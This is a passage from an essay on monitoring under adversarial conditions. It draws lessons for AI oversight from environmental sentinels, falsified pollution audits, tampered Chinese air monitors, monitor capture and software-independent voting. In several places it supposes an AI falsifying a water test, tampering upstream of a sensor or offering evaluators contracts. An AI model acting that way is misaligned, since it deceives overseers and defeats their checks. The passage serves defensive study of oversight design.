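Kwan and colleagues also tested DYCAST, a system that looks for clusters of dead-bird reports without testing the birds. Over the whole period it did no better than chance. Its sensitivity was 52 per cent in 2004 and never rose above about 6 per cent afterwards, as the public reported fewer birds. The researchers couldn't tell whether fewer birds were dying because the survivors had become resistant, or whether people had lost interest in reporting them.

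An agency looking only at dead bird reports would have seen them fall and might have concluded that the virus was disappearing. Foss, Feiszli and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemic versus endemic West Nile virus dead bird surveillance in California*, found that fewer agencies collected dead birds in 2018 to 2020 than in the early epidemic years, although most of those with regular West Nile activity still did. Those agencies can compare results from the birds with results from mosquitoes and chickens, so they can notice when reports stop tracking the virus.

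### Moss and the glass factories of Portland

Regulators in Portland, Oregon, used a cheap, dense survey of moss to decide where to put an expensive instrument. The state's Department of Environmental Quality had one permanent air monitor in the city and up to two mobile ones. It also used a computer model to estimate levels of cadmium, a metal that can cause lung cancer, from known emissions. At the permanent monitor, the model predicted 0.33 nanograms per cubic metre of air, but the instrument measured 2.6, nearly eight times as much and more than four times the state's health benchmark of 0.6. The department suspected businesses such as stained-glass makers but lacked the resources to monitor many of them.

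In December 2013, Donovan, Jovan and colleagues laid a grid of one-kilometre squares over the whole of Portland and picked a random roadside point in each, 278 in all, as they describe in *Using an epiphytic moss to identify previously unknown sources of atmospheric cadmium* (2016). They added 72 points close to existing ones, most of them between 10 and 100 metres away, to learn how much cadmium varied over short distances. At 346 of the 350 points, they found enough of one species of moss to sample on a nearby tree. Like lichens, moss takes up metals from the air and rain. They sampled in six rounds, each spread over the whole city, so that a wet week would not affect one district more than the others.

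The moss map looked very different from the department's. The highest cadmium levels were around two stained-glass factories, neither of which had a permit to emit cadmium. Distance from these factories predicted the cadmium in moss better than an index of all 124 permitted sources did. The department's model couldn't show the factories as sources because they weren't on the list it used. The researchers chose their sampling points at random, so company paperwork didn't affect where they looked.

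Dense sampling mattered because cadmium doesn't travel far. Suppose a hotspot is 600 metres across. A single monitor placed at random in a city of 278 square kilometres has about one chance in a thousand of landing in it. A grid with one random point per square kilometre has about one chance in four of sampling it, and a similar chance of sampling each of the city's other hotspots.

In October 2015 the department put an instrument 120 metres from the larger factory. Seventeen daily cadmium readings averaged 29.4 nanograms per cubic metre, 49 times the benchmark. Arsenic, which glassmakers also use, averaged 159 times its benchmark. The cadmium readings ranged from 0.8 to 195.4, so an inspector who measured on only one day might have found almost none, whereas the moss had been accumulating the metal for much longer.

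The larger factory had been on the same site since 1974, and neither factory was breaking the law. Both stopped using cadmium in February 2016, after the readings became public. Later that month, cadmium levels outside them averaged 1.1 and 0.67 nanograms. The drop in pollution after the suspected cause stopped is stronger evidence than the map alone.

In 2009, a federal monitor at a school 278 metres from the smaller factory had already recorded an average of 7.29 nanograms, 12 times the state benchmark. But a high reading at one place gives little indication of where the metal is coming from, and regulators needed the moss map to link it to the factory.

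Portland Monthly's *How Science Revealed Portland's Air Quality Crisis* (2016) puts the study's funding at $20,000, plus borrowed laboratory space. That is about $58 a sample, though the figure presumably leaves out the salaries of the government scientists who ran the study. Cadmium in moss closely matched the readings from four air monitors, but moss could not have replaced the instrument, because four points are too few to convert one measure into the other and Donovan and colleagues couldn't say exactly what period the moss represented. The survey also didn't lead to quick action, since 22 months passed between the moss collection and the first instrument readings.

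The invented water board could divide the work the same way. It could hand out cheap chlorine test strips at random addresses in every district and send the laboratory's courier wherever the strips gave odd results. It would still need some random laboratory tests, because the strips can't detect bacteria.

### Eggs, mussels and frozen tissue

Moss retains a record of a few years at most. Museum collections go back much further, and people gathered many of the specimens before anyone had a reason to distort the evidence.

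In the 1950s and 1960s, peregrine falcons in Britain were breaking their own eggs, and the naturalist Derek Ratcliffe suspected that the shells had become weaker. Egg collectors had for generations kept emptied eggshells labelled with the date and place, so he could compare old shells with new ones. To do this without breaking them, he weighed each shell and divided the weight by its length times its breadth, to allow for differences in size. In a 1967 paper in Nature, he reported that peregrine shells had become about a fifth lighter for their size. The change began abruptly in the late 1940s, soon after farmers started using the insecticide DDT.

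The timing alone couldn't identify the cause, because much else changed after the Second World War. Joseph Hickey and Daniel Anderson also found shell thinning from 1947 onward in American egg collections. They reported in Science in 1968 that herring gull eggs with more residues of DDT and related chemicals had thinner shells. Experimenters then fed ducks DDE, the substance DDT breaks down into, and the ducks laid eggs with thinner shells that cracked more often.

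The collectors had not sampled at random and probably favoured handsome or unusual eggs, but they could not have been trying to hide the effects of a chemical that nobody was yet using. Anyone who wanted to change the baseline afterwards would have had to find and alter shells in many separate collections.

Since 1986 the US government's Mussel Watch programme has collected mussels and oysters along the coast and measured the contaminants in their tissue. Unlike Warsaw's mussels, these animals are no use in an emergency, but because they accumulate chemicals as they filter water, they can reveal pollution that is too dilute or intermittent for a single water sample to detect.

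Specimen banks freeze tissue so that later researchers can test it for substances nobody measures today. Ulla Sellström and colleagues tested stored eggs of guillemots, a seabird, that others had collected in the Baltic between 1969 and 2001. In 2003 they reported that levels of certain flame retardants in the eggs had risen from the 1970s, peaked in the mid to late 1980s and then fallen quickly.

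An archive gives no early warning, but it lets an overseer run tests that nobody thought of when the sample was taken. The water board could have an outside body keep sealed duplicates of some samples, chosen at random. This would work better for metals and other stable chemicals than for bacteria, which laboratories need to culture soon after collection. An AI deciding whether to falsify a chemical result would have to consider every test that someone might run on the duplicate years later.

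### How often researchers test the link to human health

West Nile virus is unusual in having so many comparisons with human cases. Scotch, Odofin and Rabinowitz (2009), in *Linkages between animal and human health sentinel data*, searched a database of 1,661 articles about animals as sentinels and found 465 original studies that related animal disease to human disease. They classified the studies by how each one made the connection, placing some in two groups:

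| Link between animal and human data | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Described both, with no quantitative link | 57% |
| Reported no human outcomes | 23% |
| Compared strains of the disease genetically | 17% |
| Used quantitative methods to assess human risk | 6% |

The last group contains 29 papers, 11 of them on West Nile virus. Scotch and colleagues classified methods but didn't count how many predictions succeeded, so the 6 per cent figure is not a success rate. Their database doesn't cover the whole literature, and researchers have published more comparisons since. Still, a claim that some animal "is a sentinel" for a human disease may mean only that both the animal and people catch it.

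Reviews of particular hazards have reached mixed conclusions. *Animals as Sentinels of Bioterrorism Agents* (2006) concludes that cats could give early warning of a plague attack, and sheep and cattle of an anthrax attack. It finds evidence that animals would not give early warning of tularaemia, botulism or brucellosis. The evidence for sheep and cattle came from descriptive reports, not controlled studies.

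The 1979 escape of anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk shows why "early warning" needs a careful definition. Livestock died in villages up to about 50 kilometres downwind where no people fell ill, while human cases were concentrated within about four kilometres, so the animals revealed the release over a much larger area. But they gave no lead time, because the first people had symptoms two days after the release and livestock began to die after three.

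Sentinel programmes also run inside research buildings, where managers can arrange the route of exposure. *Twenty years of health monitoring in a conventional neuroscience animal facility* (2026) reviews one that protects laboratory animals from infection. Each rack has one sentinel cage at the bottom. At every cage change, usually once or twice a week, staff add a mix of soiled bedding from the rack's other cages to the sentinel cage, where it makes up about 10 per cent of the bedding. Unlike the other cages, the sentinel cage has no filter in its lid. The sentinels stay there for at least three months.

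This makes the connection between the sentinels and the other animals unusually clear, but the sentinels' exposure depends on the people who move the bedding. If only one of a rack's 40 other cages were infected, about 0.25 per cent of the sentinels' bedding would come from it, or none if someone skipped that cage. Infections that spread poorly through bedding could also go undetected. The facility therefore also tests some of the experimental animals at the end of their experiments. Those animals may have visited shared rooms for surgery or behavioural tests and caught infections there that had not yet reached the sentinels.

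## Cases in which sentinel monitoring failed

Sentinel mice in laboratories depend on soiled bedding for their exposure, especially where individually ventilated cages stop airborne infections from spreading between cages.

### Mites that did not travel in the bedding

In *Detection of Murine Astrovirus and Myocoptes musculinus in individually ventilated caging systems*, Körner, Miller and Brielmeier (2019) tested sentinel monitoring by planting infections in a rack of 63 cages. Three cages held mice with astrovirus (a common gut virus), one held mice with fur mites, and the other 59 were clean. Each week, staff mixed soiled bedding from the rack with an equal amount of fresh bedding and gave the mixture to sentinel mice housed separately. They also pinned gauze to the filter that received the rack's exhaust air and tested the dust it caught for genetic material from the virus and the mites.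 They ran the experiment seven times, exposing the sentinels for 12 weeks each time.

| Method | Runs that detected fur mites | Runs that detected astrovirus |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic test of exhaust dust | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Genetic test of sentinels' fur or droppings | 0 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Antibody test of sentinels' blood | n/a | 5 of 7 |

The dust revealed the virus within a week in six runs and the mites within a week in five. The sentinels took two to ten weeks to show the virus. In one run their droppings tested positive but they never produced antibodies, perhaps because dead virus had passed through their guts. A laboratory that relied on antibodies would have missed the infection in two of seven runs.

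Seven detections in seven runs are compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 65 per cent. In the last two runs the virus also spread to cages that were supposed to be clean, which may have made it easier to detect. The dust test can also give positive results for weeks after treatment because it picks up DNA from dead mites.

Other researchers have had more success with bedding. *Efficacy of Soiled Bedding Transfer for Transmission of Mouse and Rat Infections* (De Bruin, van de Ven and Hooijmans, 2016) reviewed 15 studies and found that fur mites reached the sentinels in all four that tested for them. But the review counted a study as a success if even one sentinel caught the infection, and Körner and colleagues cite one of the four as evidence against using bedding to detect mites. The share of bedding that comes from infested mice may also matter. In another of the four, sentinels caught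 mites when that share was 2.5 per cent. If Körner and colleagues' staff took equal amounts from every cage, the infested cage supplied only about 0.8 per cent.

The clearest failure in the review involved Sendai virus, a respiratory virus that bedding did not transmit in either of the two studies that tested this. Two studies are too few to conclude that bedding never transmits respiratory infections, but a laboratory worried about Sendai virus would be unwise to rely on bedding to detect it.

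Exhaust dust sampling also works only if the dust reaches the collection point. *Health Monitoring of Laboratory Rodent Colonies* explains that whether staff can sample a whole rack at once depends on where the system filters its air. Körner and colleagues therefore advise laboratories to test the method on their own racks. They could tell that their sentinels were missing mites only because they knew which cage had them. An ordinary laboratory would have taken the twelve weeks of clean results to mean that it had no mites.

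### Chickens tested for a different virus

Japanese encephalitis is a mosquito-borne disease that can cause fatal inflammation of the brain. Before 2022, nobody had recorded the virus in south-eastern Australia. The state of New South Wales kept sentinel chickens there in eight inland flocks of 15 birds. According to NSW Health's *NSW Arbovirus Surveillance Program Annual report 2021-2022*, the programme collected 2,067 blood samples that season and routinely tested them for antibodies to two related viruses, Murray Valley encephalitis and Kunjin. No laboratory was routinely testing chickens or mosquitoes for Japanese encephalitis.

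Animal-health experts found the outbreak when they tested for Japanese encephalitis virus after large commercial piggeries noticed a rise in stillborn piglets. *Japanese Encephalitis Virus* (Mackenzie, Williams and colleagues, 2022) dates the first reports, from eight farms in three states, to late February 2022. The virus eventually reached more than 80 farms, and by November there had been 42 human cases and seven deaths. The earliest known patient fell ill in late December 2021, about two months before anyone identified the outbreak.

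Like the chicken programme, doctors missed the virus. *New Detection of Locally Acquired Japanese Encephalitis Virus Using Clinical Metagenomics* describes a patient in New South Wales who died without a diagnosis before anyone knew the virus was in the state. A laboratory later found it by sequencing the genetic material in brain tissue, a method that doesn't require guessing the cause beforehand.

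The programme had kept its samples, so laboratories could test them later. NSW Health's *Mosquito-borne disease surveillance* shows that mosquitoes caught at Wagga Wagga on 10 January and at Forbes on 17 and 24 January carried the virus. The laboratories did not test them for it until 27 March and 2 April, up to 82 days after collection. Prompt testing might have given warning about six weeks before the piglets did, but not before the first patient fell ill.

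Adding Japanese encephalitis to the chickens' blood test would have helped much less, because it would have confirmed the outbreak without giving useful warning. Four chickens had antibodies to the virus, but the earliest positive sample dates from 28 February, when the pig farms were already reporting the disease. One of the four had tested negative eight days earlier.

*The Changing Epidemiology of Murray Valley Encephalitis in Australia* reports that sentinel chicken flocks detected the virus in New South Wales in February and March 2011. In the 2021–22 season the flocks showed no sign of it, although NSW Health recorded one human case.

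With a broader first test, such a programme would depend less on guessing the right virus. *Rainfall and sentinel chicken seroconversions predict human cases of Murray Valley encephalitis* describes how Western Australia first tests its chickens for antibodies to any flavivirus, the group that includes all these viruses, and then tests the positive samples for Murray Valley encephalitis and Kunjin. A bird that is positive on the first test but negative on both of the others may have been exposed to an unexpected virus. But related viruses can produce similar antibodies, so a positive result on the broad test is harder to interpret. *First Serological Evidence of Exposure to Japanese Encephalitis Virus in Feral Pigs* reports signs of the virus in Western Australia between 2022 and 2024 and discusses this difficulty.

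In early 2021 a woman on the Tiwi Islands, off Australia's northern coast, died of Japanese encephalitis, which was also a reason to update the test. Mackenzie and colleagues report that the authorities then increased animal testing in the north, but the programme in New South Wales did not add the virus until after the outbreak. It now tests all its samples for Japanese encephalitis, but it could still miss another unfamiliar virus.

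The piglets helped against an unexpected virus, though nobody had chosen them as sentinels. Farmers watch for dead piglets whatever the cause. Residents' complaints could be useful in the same way in the invented city, because a household can report stomach illness without knowing which bacterium to suspect.

### Dead birds that people stopped reporting

A channel that once worked can also weaken gradually. Californians made 223,855 reports of dead birds in 2004–2006 but 19,859 in 2018–2020, a fall of 91 per cent. Foss and colleagues compared how often each monitoring method was the first to find West Nile virus in a county, counting only counties where at least two methods found it. Dead birds were first in 27 of 34 counties in 2005 and in seven of 22 in 2020. The average first detection in dead birds moved from week 24 to week 28, while the average in mosquitoes stayed at week 27. Mosquitoes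 had an advantage in 2020 because agencies tested about 50 per cent more of them than in 2005.

The loss of birds explains part of the decline in reports of dead crows. A long-running survey suggests that California's crow population fell by about 4.9 per cent a year, which would roughly halve it between the two periods. But reports fell by 93 per cent, so people made about 85 per cent fewer reports per living crow.

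Reports of dead ravens fell by 86 per cent even though raven numbers grew by about 3.6 per cent a year. A decline in the virus can't explain the fall, because only 11 per cent of the dead ravens tested had carried it even in the early period. Most of the fall probably came from people reporting less. The comparison with crows is rough, since the two species favour different places, but it suggests that public fatigue weakened the channel at least as much as the loss of crows did.

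Publicity was intense when the virus was new, but mosquito agencies later turned the public's attention to invasive mosquitoes that spread other diseases. Foss and colleagues note that reports of dead birds often rise after a press release, so an agency that receives more reports may be seeing the effect of its own publicity.

Dead birds also became weaker evidence of the virus. The share of tested birds that carried it fell from 56 per cent in 2004 to 12 per cent in 2019. Because so many birds die of other causes, agencies now rely more on laboratory results than on the number of dead birds reported.

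An outbreak can kill the animals that reveal it. *Dead Crow Density and West Nile Virus Monitoring, New York* examined a warning threshold of 0.1 dead crows per square mile per week in New York State. Between 2000 and 2003, 148 of 163 patients lived in counties that had passed this threshold by the week they fell ill. One exception was Suffolk County in 2002. It had recorded 5,788 dead crows in 2000 and 2,953 in 2001, so too few crows may have been left to give a signal. Immunity is a less likely explanation, since researchers found few living crows with antibodies.

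Immunity matters more in birds that often survive the virus. Foss and colleagues cite research from southern California in which immune sparrows and finches held the virus back until young birds without immunity replaced them. This produced a cycle of about three years, so a quiet season in the middle of it does not mean the virus has gone.

Populations may also become tolerant of a hazard over generations. *Ecological Uses of Vertebrate Indicator Species* (Landres, Verner and Thomas, 1988) suggests that small, fast-breeding species could evolve to be less sensitive to a hazard and so less useful as indicators, but it gives no measured example. The closest example here is from experiments on house sparrows, in which the original American strain of West Nile virus reached lower levels in the birds' blood over the years. Newer strains reached higher levels, so the sparrows had not become tolerant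 of the virus in general.

An overseer can watch for this kind of decline by tracking something that should stay fairly constant, as the raven reports do here. If the invented city's residents made 400 complaints a week last year and now make 40, a week without complaints about the Harbour's water is much less reassuring than it was.

### Eighteen years at Minamata

At Minamata in southern Japan, people saw clear warning signs in animals. A chemical factory there began making acetaldehyde, an industrial chemical, in 1932. The process also produced methylmercury, which damages the nervous system, and the factory discharged it into the sea. *Lessons From an Early-stage Epidemiological Study of Minamata Disease* reports that as production grew, residents noticed fish swimming wildly at the surface, seabirds that could not fly, and cats that drooled and ran in circles.

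| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 1950 | Residents begin to notice strange behaviour in animals |
| 1953 | The first people fall ill, as doctors later work out |
| 1 May 1956 | Doctors report the unknown disease to the local health centre |
| 4 November 1956 | The prefecture warns people not to eat seafood from the bay |
| 1959 | Researchers identify methylmercury as the cause |
| 1960 | Acetaldehyde production peaks |
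| 1968 | Production stops |

The cats in Minamata met Halliday's conditions for a good sentinel about as well as any animal could. Their symptoms were obvious, they lived with the people at risk, and they ate the same fish. Yet for at least six years, the residents did not understand the cats' behaviour. *Atlantic Bottlenose Dolphins (Tursiops truncatus) as A Sentinel for Exposure to Mercury* contrasts them with miners, who knew what a distressed canary meant.

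The cats' lead time is uncertain. *Adverse Effects of Methylmercury* describes their disease as still recent in 1956, while other accounts date the first strange behaviour to around 1950. Even the earlier date is only about three years before the first known human cases, which occurred some time before doctors reported the disease.

Most of the delay came after the official report. The factory did not stop production for another 12 years, and its output rose for the first four. Within weeks of the report, a committee of medical experts had found 30 more patients, many from fishing families. In one family, eight of 11 members were ill. The experts suspected that a metal had contaminated the seafood, and the prefecture issued its warning the day after they reported this. But the health ministry in Tokyo did not approve a ban, because it was uncertain whether seafood in general was causing the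 disease.

Researchers disagree about whether the ministry needed to know more. Tsuda, Yorifuji and Harada (2011), in *Environmental Health Research Implications of Methylmercury*, criticise the earlier review for suggesting that the search for the exact cause delayed action. They argue that officials can stop an outbreak once they know its source and how it reaches people. Investigators had linked the disease to contaminated seafood by 1956, three years before they identified methylmercury.

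Tsuda and colleagues have the stronger argument. A ban would have hurt fishing families, and closing a fishery whenever a few cats fell ill would often be a mistake. But by November 1956 the evidence included dozens of human patients as well as the cats. A sentinel usually shows that something is harmful without showing what it is, so requiring officials to identify the poison before they act makes almost any sentinel useless.

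The delay had consequences well beyond the bay's first patients. *Our evolved understanding of the human health risks of mercury* describes a second outbreak, reported in 1965 in Niigata Prefecture, where another company's plant had released methylmercury into a river basin. Around Minamata, the authorities had recognised 2,282 patients by January 2019. *Survey of the Extent of the Persisting Effects of Methylmercury Pollution* estimates that about 500,000 people may have been exposed and notes that very few comprehensive health surveys have been carried out. The official count therefore depends partly on who applied for recognition.

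### One species as a guide to many

The methylmercury that poisoned the cats also poisoned people, but managers of American national forests relied on a much weaker connection. Federal regulations required them to choose "management indicator species" and use changes in those species' numbers to judge how logging and other activities affected other species. Landres and colleagues cite a proposal to manage 414 species of forest vertebrates by looking after elk and three species of hawk.

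The idea seems most plausible for a *guild*, a group of species that use the same kind of resource, such as birds that feed on insects in bark. Some ecologists had argued that a manager could learn how every member of a guild had fared by monitoring one. Landres and colleagues object that members of a guild may differ in where they nest, what hunts them and where they spend the winter. They may also compete, so that one species does well at another's expense.

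Field evidence supports the objection. One study compared 19 bird species, in five guilds, between managed and undisturbed forests in Oregon. In four of the guilds, some species increased while others decreased. The fifth guild had only two species, which changed in the same direction. Two species that changed independently, each as likely to rise as to fall, would do that half the time, so this result is weak evidence for the method.

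Agencies' choice of indicators added to the problem. One forest's draft plan proposed the raccoon as an indicator of riverbank condition, although raccoons thrive on human rubbish. Elk numbers depend partly on hunting. Federal guidelines for a related method let assessors favour species they already had plenty of data on, even if a less studied species would react more strongly. Managers may also preserve what the indicator species needs and neglect everything else.

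Indicators could also be expensive to monitor. Landres and colleagues cite an estimate that reliably detecting a 10 per cent change in the numbers of one woodpecker species would cost more than $1 million a year. Before relying on an indicator, a manager also has to find out where, when and why it tracks the species of interest, which can take more work than counting those species directly. However, direct counting covers only what someone has decided to count.

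Indicators may still be useful for a narrow, tested purpose. Landres and colleagues accept their use for pollutants, where researchers have often established cause and effect, as with lichens and sulphur dioxide. They add that measuring the pollutant directly may often be cheaper and more accurate. Portland's moss survey avoided both problems by making a limited claim about cadmium, which regulators then checked with an instrument. Frogs worked less well as a general warning of pollution, although they reacted strongly to one class of chemicals.

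High Country News reports that the Forest Service's 2008 rules dropped the requirement to monitor indicator species as unfeasible, and that environmental groups sued. Taylor McKinnon of the Center for Biological Diversity, one of those groups, argued that the monitoring helped hold the agency accountable and called it "the hard measure". This is reasonable, because an agency can explain away a falling count less easily than a broken promise to manage the whole ecosystem. But the argument is weaker because each national forest selected its own indicator species, and so helped choose the evidence by which others would judge it.

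### What to ask of a proposed channel

These failures suggest five questions for an overseer who is considering a new way to check an AI:

- If the AI caused the problem, how would any trace of it reach this channel, and has anyone planted a real example to make sure that it does?
- Would the channel react to a kind of harm that nobody had thought to test for?
- If the alarms stopped, how could the overseer tell whether the problem had gone away or the people, animals or devices that raised them had stopped responding?
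- Who has to act on an alarm, how soon, and can they act before anyone has found the exact cause?
- What evidence shows that this measurement tracks the other behaviour the overseer cares about, and did anyone other than the AI or its developer choose it?

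## Institutions where the monitored party handles the data

How well sentinels such as mussels detect chemicals and viruses is a poor guide to how well a check will work against an opponent, because chemicals and viruses do not try to fool the sentinel. People often try to fool whoever monitors them, especially when their income or promotion depends on the readings. Better evidence comes from regulators, election officials and nuclear inspectors, who have long had to judge people and machines by data that those same people and machines handled.

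### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the chimney gases and waste water, and reports to the state's pollution control board. But the factory chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports violations may lose a client. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably reporting measurements they never took.

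Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on a randomised trial that covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For about half the plants, they changed the system in four ways during 2009 and 2010:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges that never audited this class of plant made unannounced *back-checks* on a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the audit.
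- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The colleges also back-checked some of the other plants without warning the auditors there. Those auditors had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in chimney gas, but the colleges found 59 per cent of plants above it. Out of 100 plants, only 41 met the limit, so at least 52 of the 93 favourable reports were wrong. Even if the auditors never failed a plant that met the limit, they passed 52 of the 59 violators, so a favourable report lowered the probability of a violation only from 59 to 56 per cent (a likelihood ratio of about 0.88). Emissions vary from week to week, which would explain some mismatches, but not why they so often favoured the plant.

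The false readings also had a pattern. Auditors tended to write down a figure between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, which showed compliance without looking suspiciously good:

| Particle readings just below the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

A regulator could have noticed this bunching without visiting any plants. But the same pattern could have come from plants running their equipment just well enough to meet the limit, an explanation that the back-checks ruled out.

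Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limits. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the reformed plants, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the comparison plants. A few very dirty comparison plants account for part of this difference, which shrinks to 0.11 if the highest 1 per cent of readings are capped. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. The board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly above it had little reason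 to change even when its auditor reported accurately.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when payment for accuracy began, which suggests that the payment mattered, but they didn't assign that change at random. The parts probably depend on one another. An auditor could still take a bribe under random assignment alone, or gain clients from a reputation for leniency under back-checks alone. The back-checks made repeated falsification risky. By the random-check formula, if an auditor falsified readings at ten plants, a college had an 89 per cent chance of visiting at least one of them.

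### Automatic air monitors in China

While the Gujarat reform changed the incentives of the people taking the measurements, China tried to give local officials less opportunity to alter them. Local environmental bureaus used to collect air-quality readings and pass them to the central government, which judged city leaders partly on the results. A bureau could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number. In 2012 the government began linking monitoring stations into a network that sent readings to Beijing and published them in real time.

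*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He et al., 2022) uses the switch to automated monitoring to estimate how much pollution the bureaus had been hiding. It compares readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city switched. Automating a station doesn't make the air dirtier, so a sudden jump on that date would suggest that the earlier readings had been too low.

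Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the average after automation. The old system apparently left about a third of the pollution unreported. The stations kept using the same equipment and method to measure PM10, so new instruments can't explain the jump.

Pollution could really have risen at the same time, particularly if cities chose convenient dates. Greenstone and colleagues therefore checked satellite measurements of how much sunlight particles in the air block. These are a crude guide to what people breathe, because they cover the whole depth of the atmosphere and only monthly figures were usable. But local officials couldn't alter them, and they showed no jump. Readings from US consulates in five Chinese cities showed none either. The jump in reported PM10 was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in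 cities that automated exactly on the government's deadline and so had less chance to pick a convenient date.

The satellite could not have replaced the ground stations, but it was useful because it was accurate enough to rule out a large, sudden change in the air. An overseer can often afford a rough independent measurement when a precise one would cost too much.

The results for other pollutants also suggest manipulation. PM10 determined a city's official pollution index more than 90 per cent of the time, so officials had much less reason to falsify readings of other pollutants. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 per cent after automation, and reported sulphur dioxide showed no clear change.

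The amount of hidden pollution varied greatly between cities. Of 74 cities with reasonably complete data, 33 showed a statistically clear jump, and in 12 the estimate exceeded 75 micrograms. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to under-report more. A central official who corrected every city's old figures by the national average would have overestimated pollution in honest cities and still underestimated it in the worst ones.

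### Cotton in the samplers at Xi'an

Automation protected readings once the instrument had taken them, but in early 2016 officials in the city of Xi'an interfered before that point. According to the summary of their court judgment on InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, a station in the Chang'an district sent its readings to Beijing every hour. A company from another city maintained the station, and nobody else could enter without permission. When the station moved to a new rooftop, the head of the district's monitoring unit obtained a key and memorised the password.

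According to Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018), he and his subordinates tampered with the equipment 28 times in February and early March, mainly by stuffing cotton padding into the air samplers. He told the court that the director of the district's environmental bureau had ordered them "to do whatever it takes to push down pollution readings".

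The cotton filtered out particles before they reached the instrument, so the instrument accurately measured filtered air and the network correctly sent the result to Beijing. A secure data link would likewise not protect against an AI that dosed the pipe just upstream of a chlorine sensor.

Readings from nearby stations exposed the fraud. Between 7 and 10 p.m. on 5 March, PM10 at the Chang'an station fell by 41 per cent, from 361 to 213, while the average at neighbouring stations rose by 14 per cent. The next afternoon, the station's reading jumped from 188 to 426 within an hour, while readings at neighbouring stations barely changed. Two of the officials deleted surveillance footage, but they could not delete the neighbouring stations' readings, which were already in Beijing. The court sentenced five people to between 15 and 22 months in prison for disrupting a computer system, reasoning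 that the samplers were part of that system.

By then, the ministry had already used the false readings in its national rankings. The officials had also made the tampering easy to detect by lowering the readings so much. In another Xi'an district, where the local bureau's chief also went to prison, Caixin reports that a blocked sampler recorded about 15 micrograms of fine particles when nearby sites recorded more than four times as much. A steady reduction of 10 per cent would have been much harder to distinguish from a slightly cleaner street, and if every station in the city had under-reported by the same proportion, comparing stations would not have exposed it. Court records include only tampering that was detected, so they may omit these subtler forms.

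### Monitors with something to gain

In 2016 the central government took the stations away from the cities. It hired six private firms to run them, paid the firms itself, and gave each one cities scattered across several provinces to make it harder for local officials to build close ties with them. This resembles the central assignment and central payment in the Gujarat reform.

In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) present evidence that cities got around the reform through contracts with the firms that ran their monitoring stations. The firms also sold monitoring equipment and services, which local governments were free to buy. Before the reform, about one in eight city–firm pairs signed a contract in a given quarter. Afterwards, that probability rose by 16.6 percentage points more for pairs in which the firm ran the city's stations than for other pairs. Once a city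 had signed such a contract, its stations reported pollution levels between 3.3 and 5 per cent lower, but satellite measurements showed no significant change.

The contracts were not secret or obviously improper, and Fisman and colleagues did not observe anyone changing a reading. Satellite data are also a weak check on a difference of 4 per cent. Their interpretation is more convincing because the rise in contracts came mainly from cities whose top official was still young enough for promotion. Cities that signed contracts also took less action against polluters near the stations than against those farther away. Fisman and colleagues estimate that the contracts undid between 65 and 130 per cent of the reform's benefit in the more polluted cities, but this very rough range relies on another study's estimate of the benefit.

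An overseer who pays the monitor directly should therefore ask what else the monitored party can offer the monitor. China could have barred the six firms from doing other business in the cities they monitored, though Fisman and colleagues suggest that this might have discouraged firms from bidding. An AI developer might similarly offer an outside evaluator a consulting contract or generous access to its models.

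### Elections that can survive faulty software

Election officials face this problem when the monitored party is a voting machine. A touch-screen machine that keeps only electronic records might miscount because of a bug or malicious code, and its records would show the wrong total as correct. *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) proposes that voting systems be *software-independent*, meaning that an undetected change or error in the software cannot cause an undetectable error in the election result.

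The definition allows the software to be wrong, but requires that something outside the software could reveal a wrong result. In the published version of the paper, Rivest (2008) tests for this with a thought experiment in which an attacker can secretly replace any software in the system. If the attacker could then change the winner without fear of detection, the system depends on its software. Rivest's principle, "Verify the election results, not the voting system", avoids the nearly impossible task of proving that a large program has no serious faults.

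Paper ballots that voters fill in by hand and feed into a scanner meet the standard. The scanner may miscount, but officials can recount the paper. Rivest calls such a system *strongly* software-independent because officials can also correct the result without holding another election. Under a *weakly* software-independent system, they could discover that the result was wrong but could not recover the right one.

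Rivest also explains why some alternatives fall short. Officials can run a machine through a mock election on polling day, but malicious code might detect the test and work correctly until it ends. They could have machines from two companies record every vote, but then the result would depend on two pieces of software. Checking that a machine runs the certified program doesn't show that the program is free of errors.

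The standard describes what a system makes possible, not what people do with it. A touch-screen machine that prints a completed ballot qualifies if enough voters read the printout and report mistakes. For a study published in 2020, Matthew Bernhard and colleagues held a mock election at public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, with machines that changed one vote on every printed ballot. When nobody prompted participants to check, only 6.6 per cent told a poll worker that something was wrong. If a voter doesn't notice an error on the printout, a later recount will count the wrong vote.

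### A risk-limiting audit, worked through

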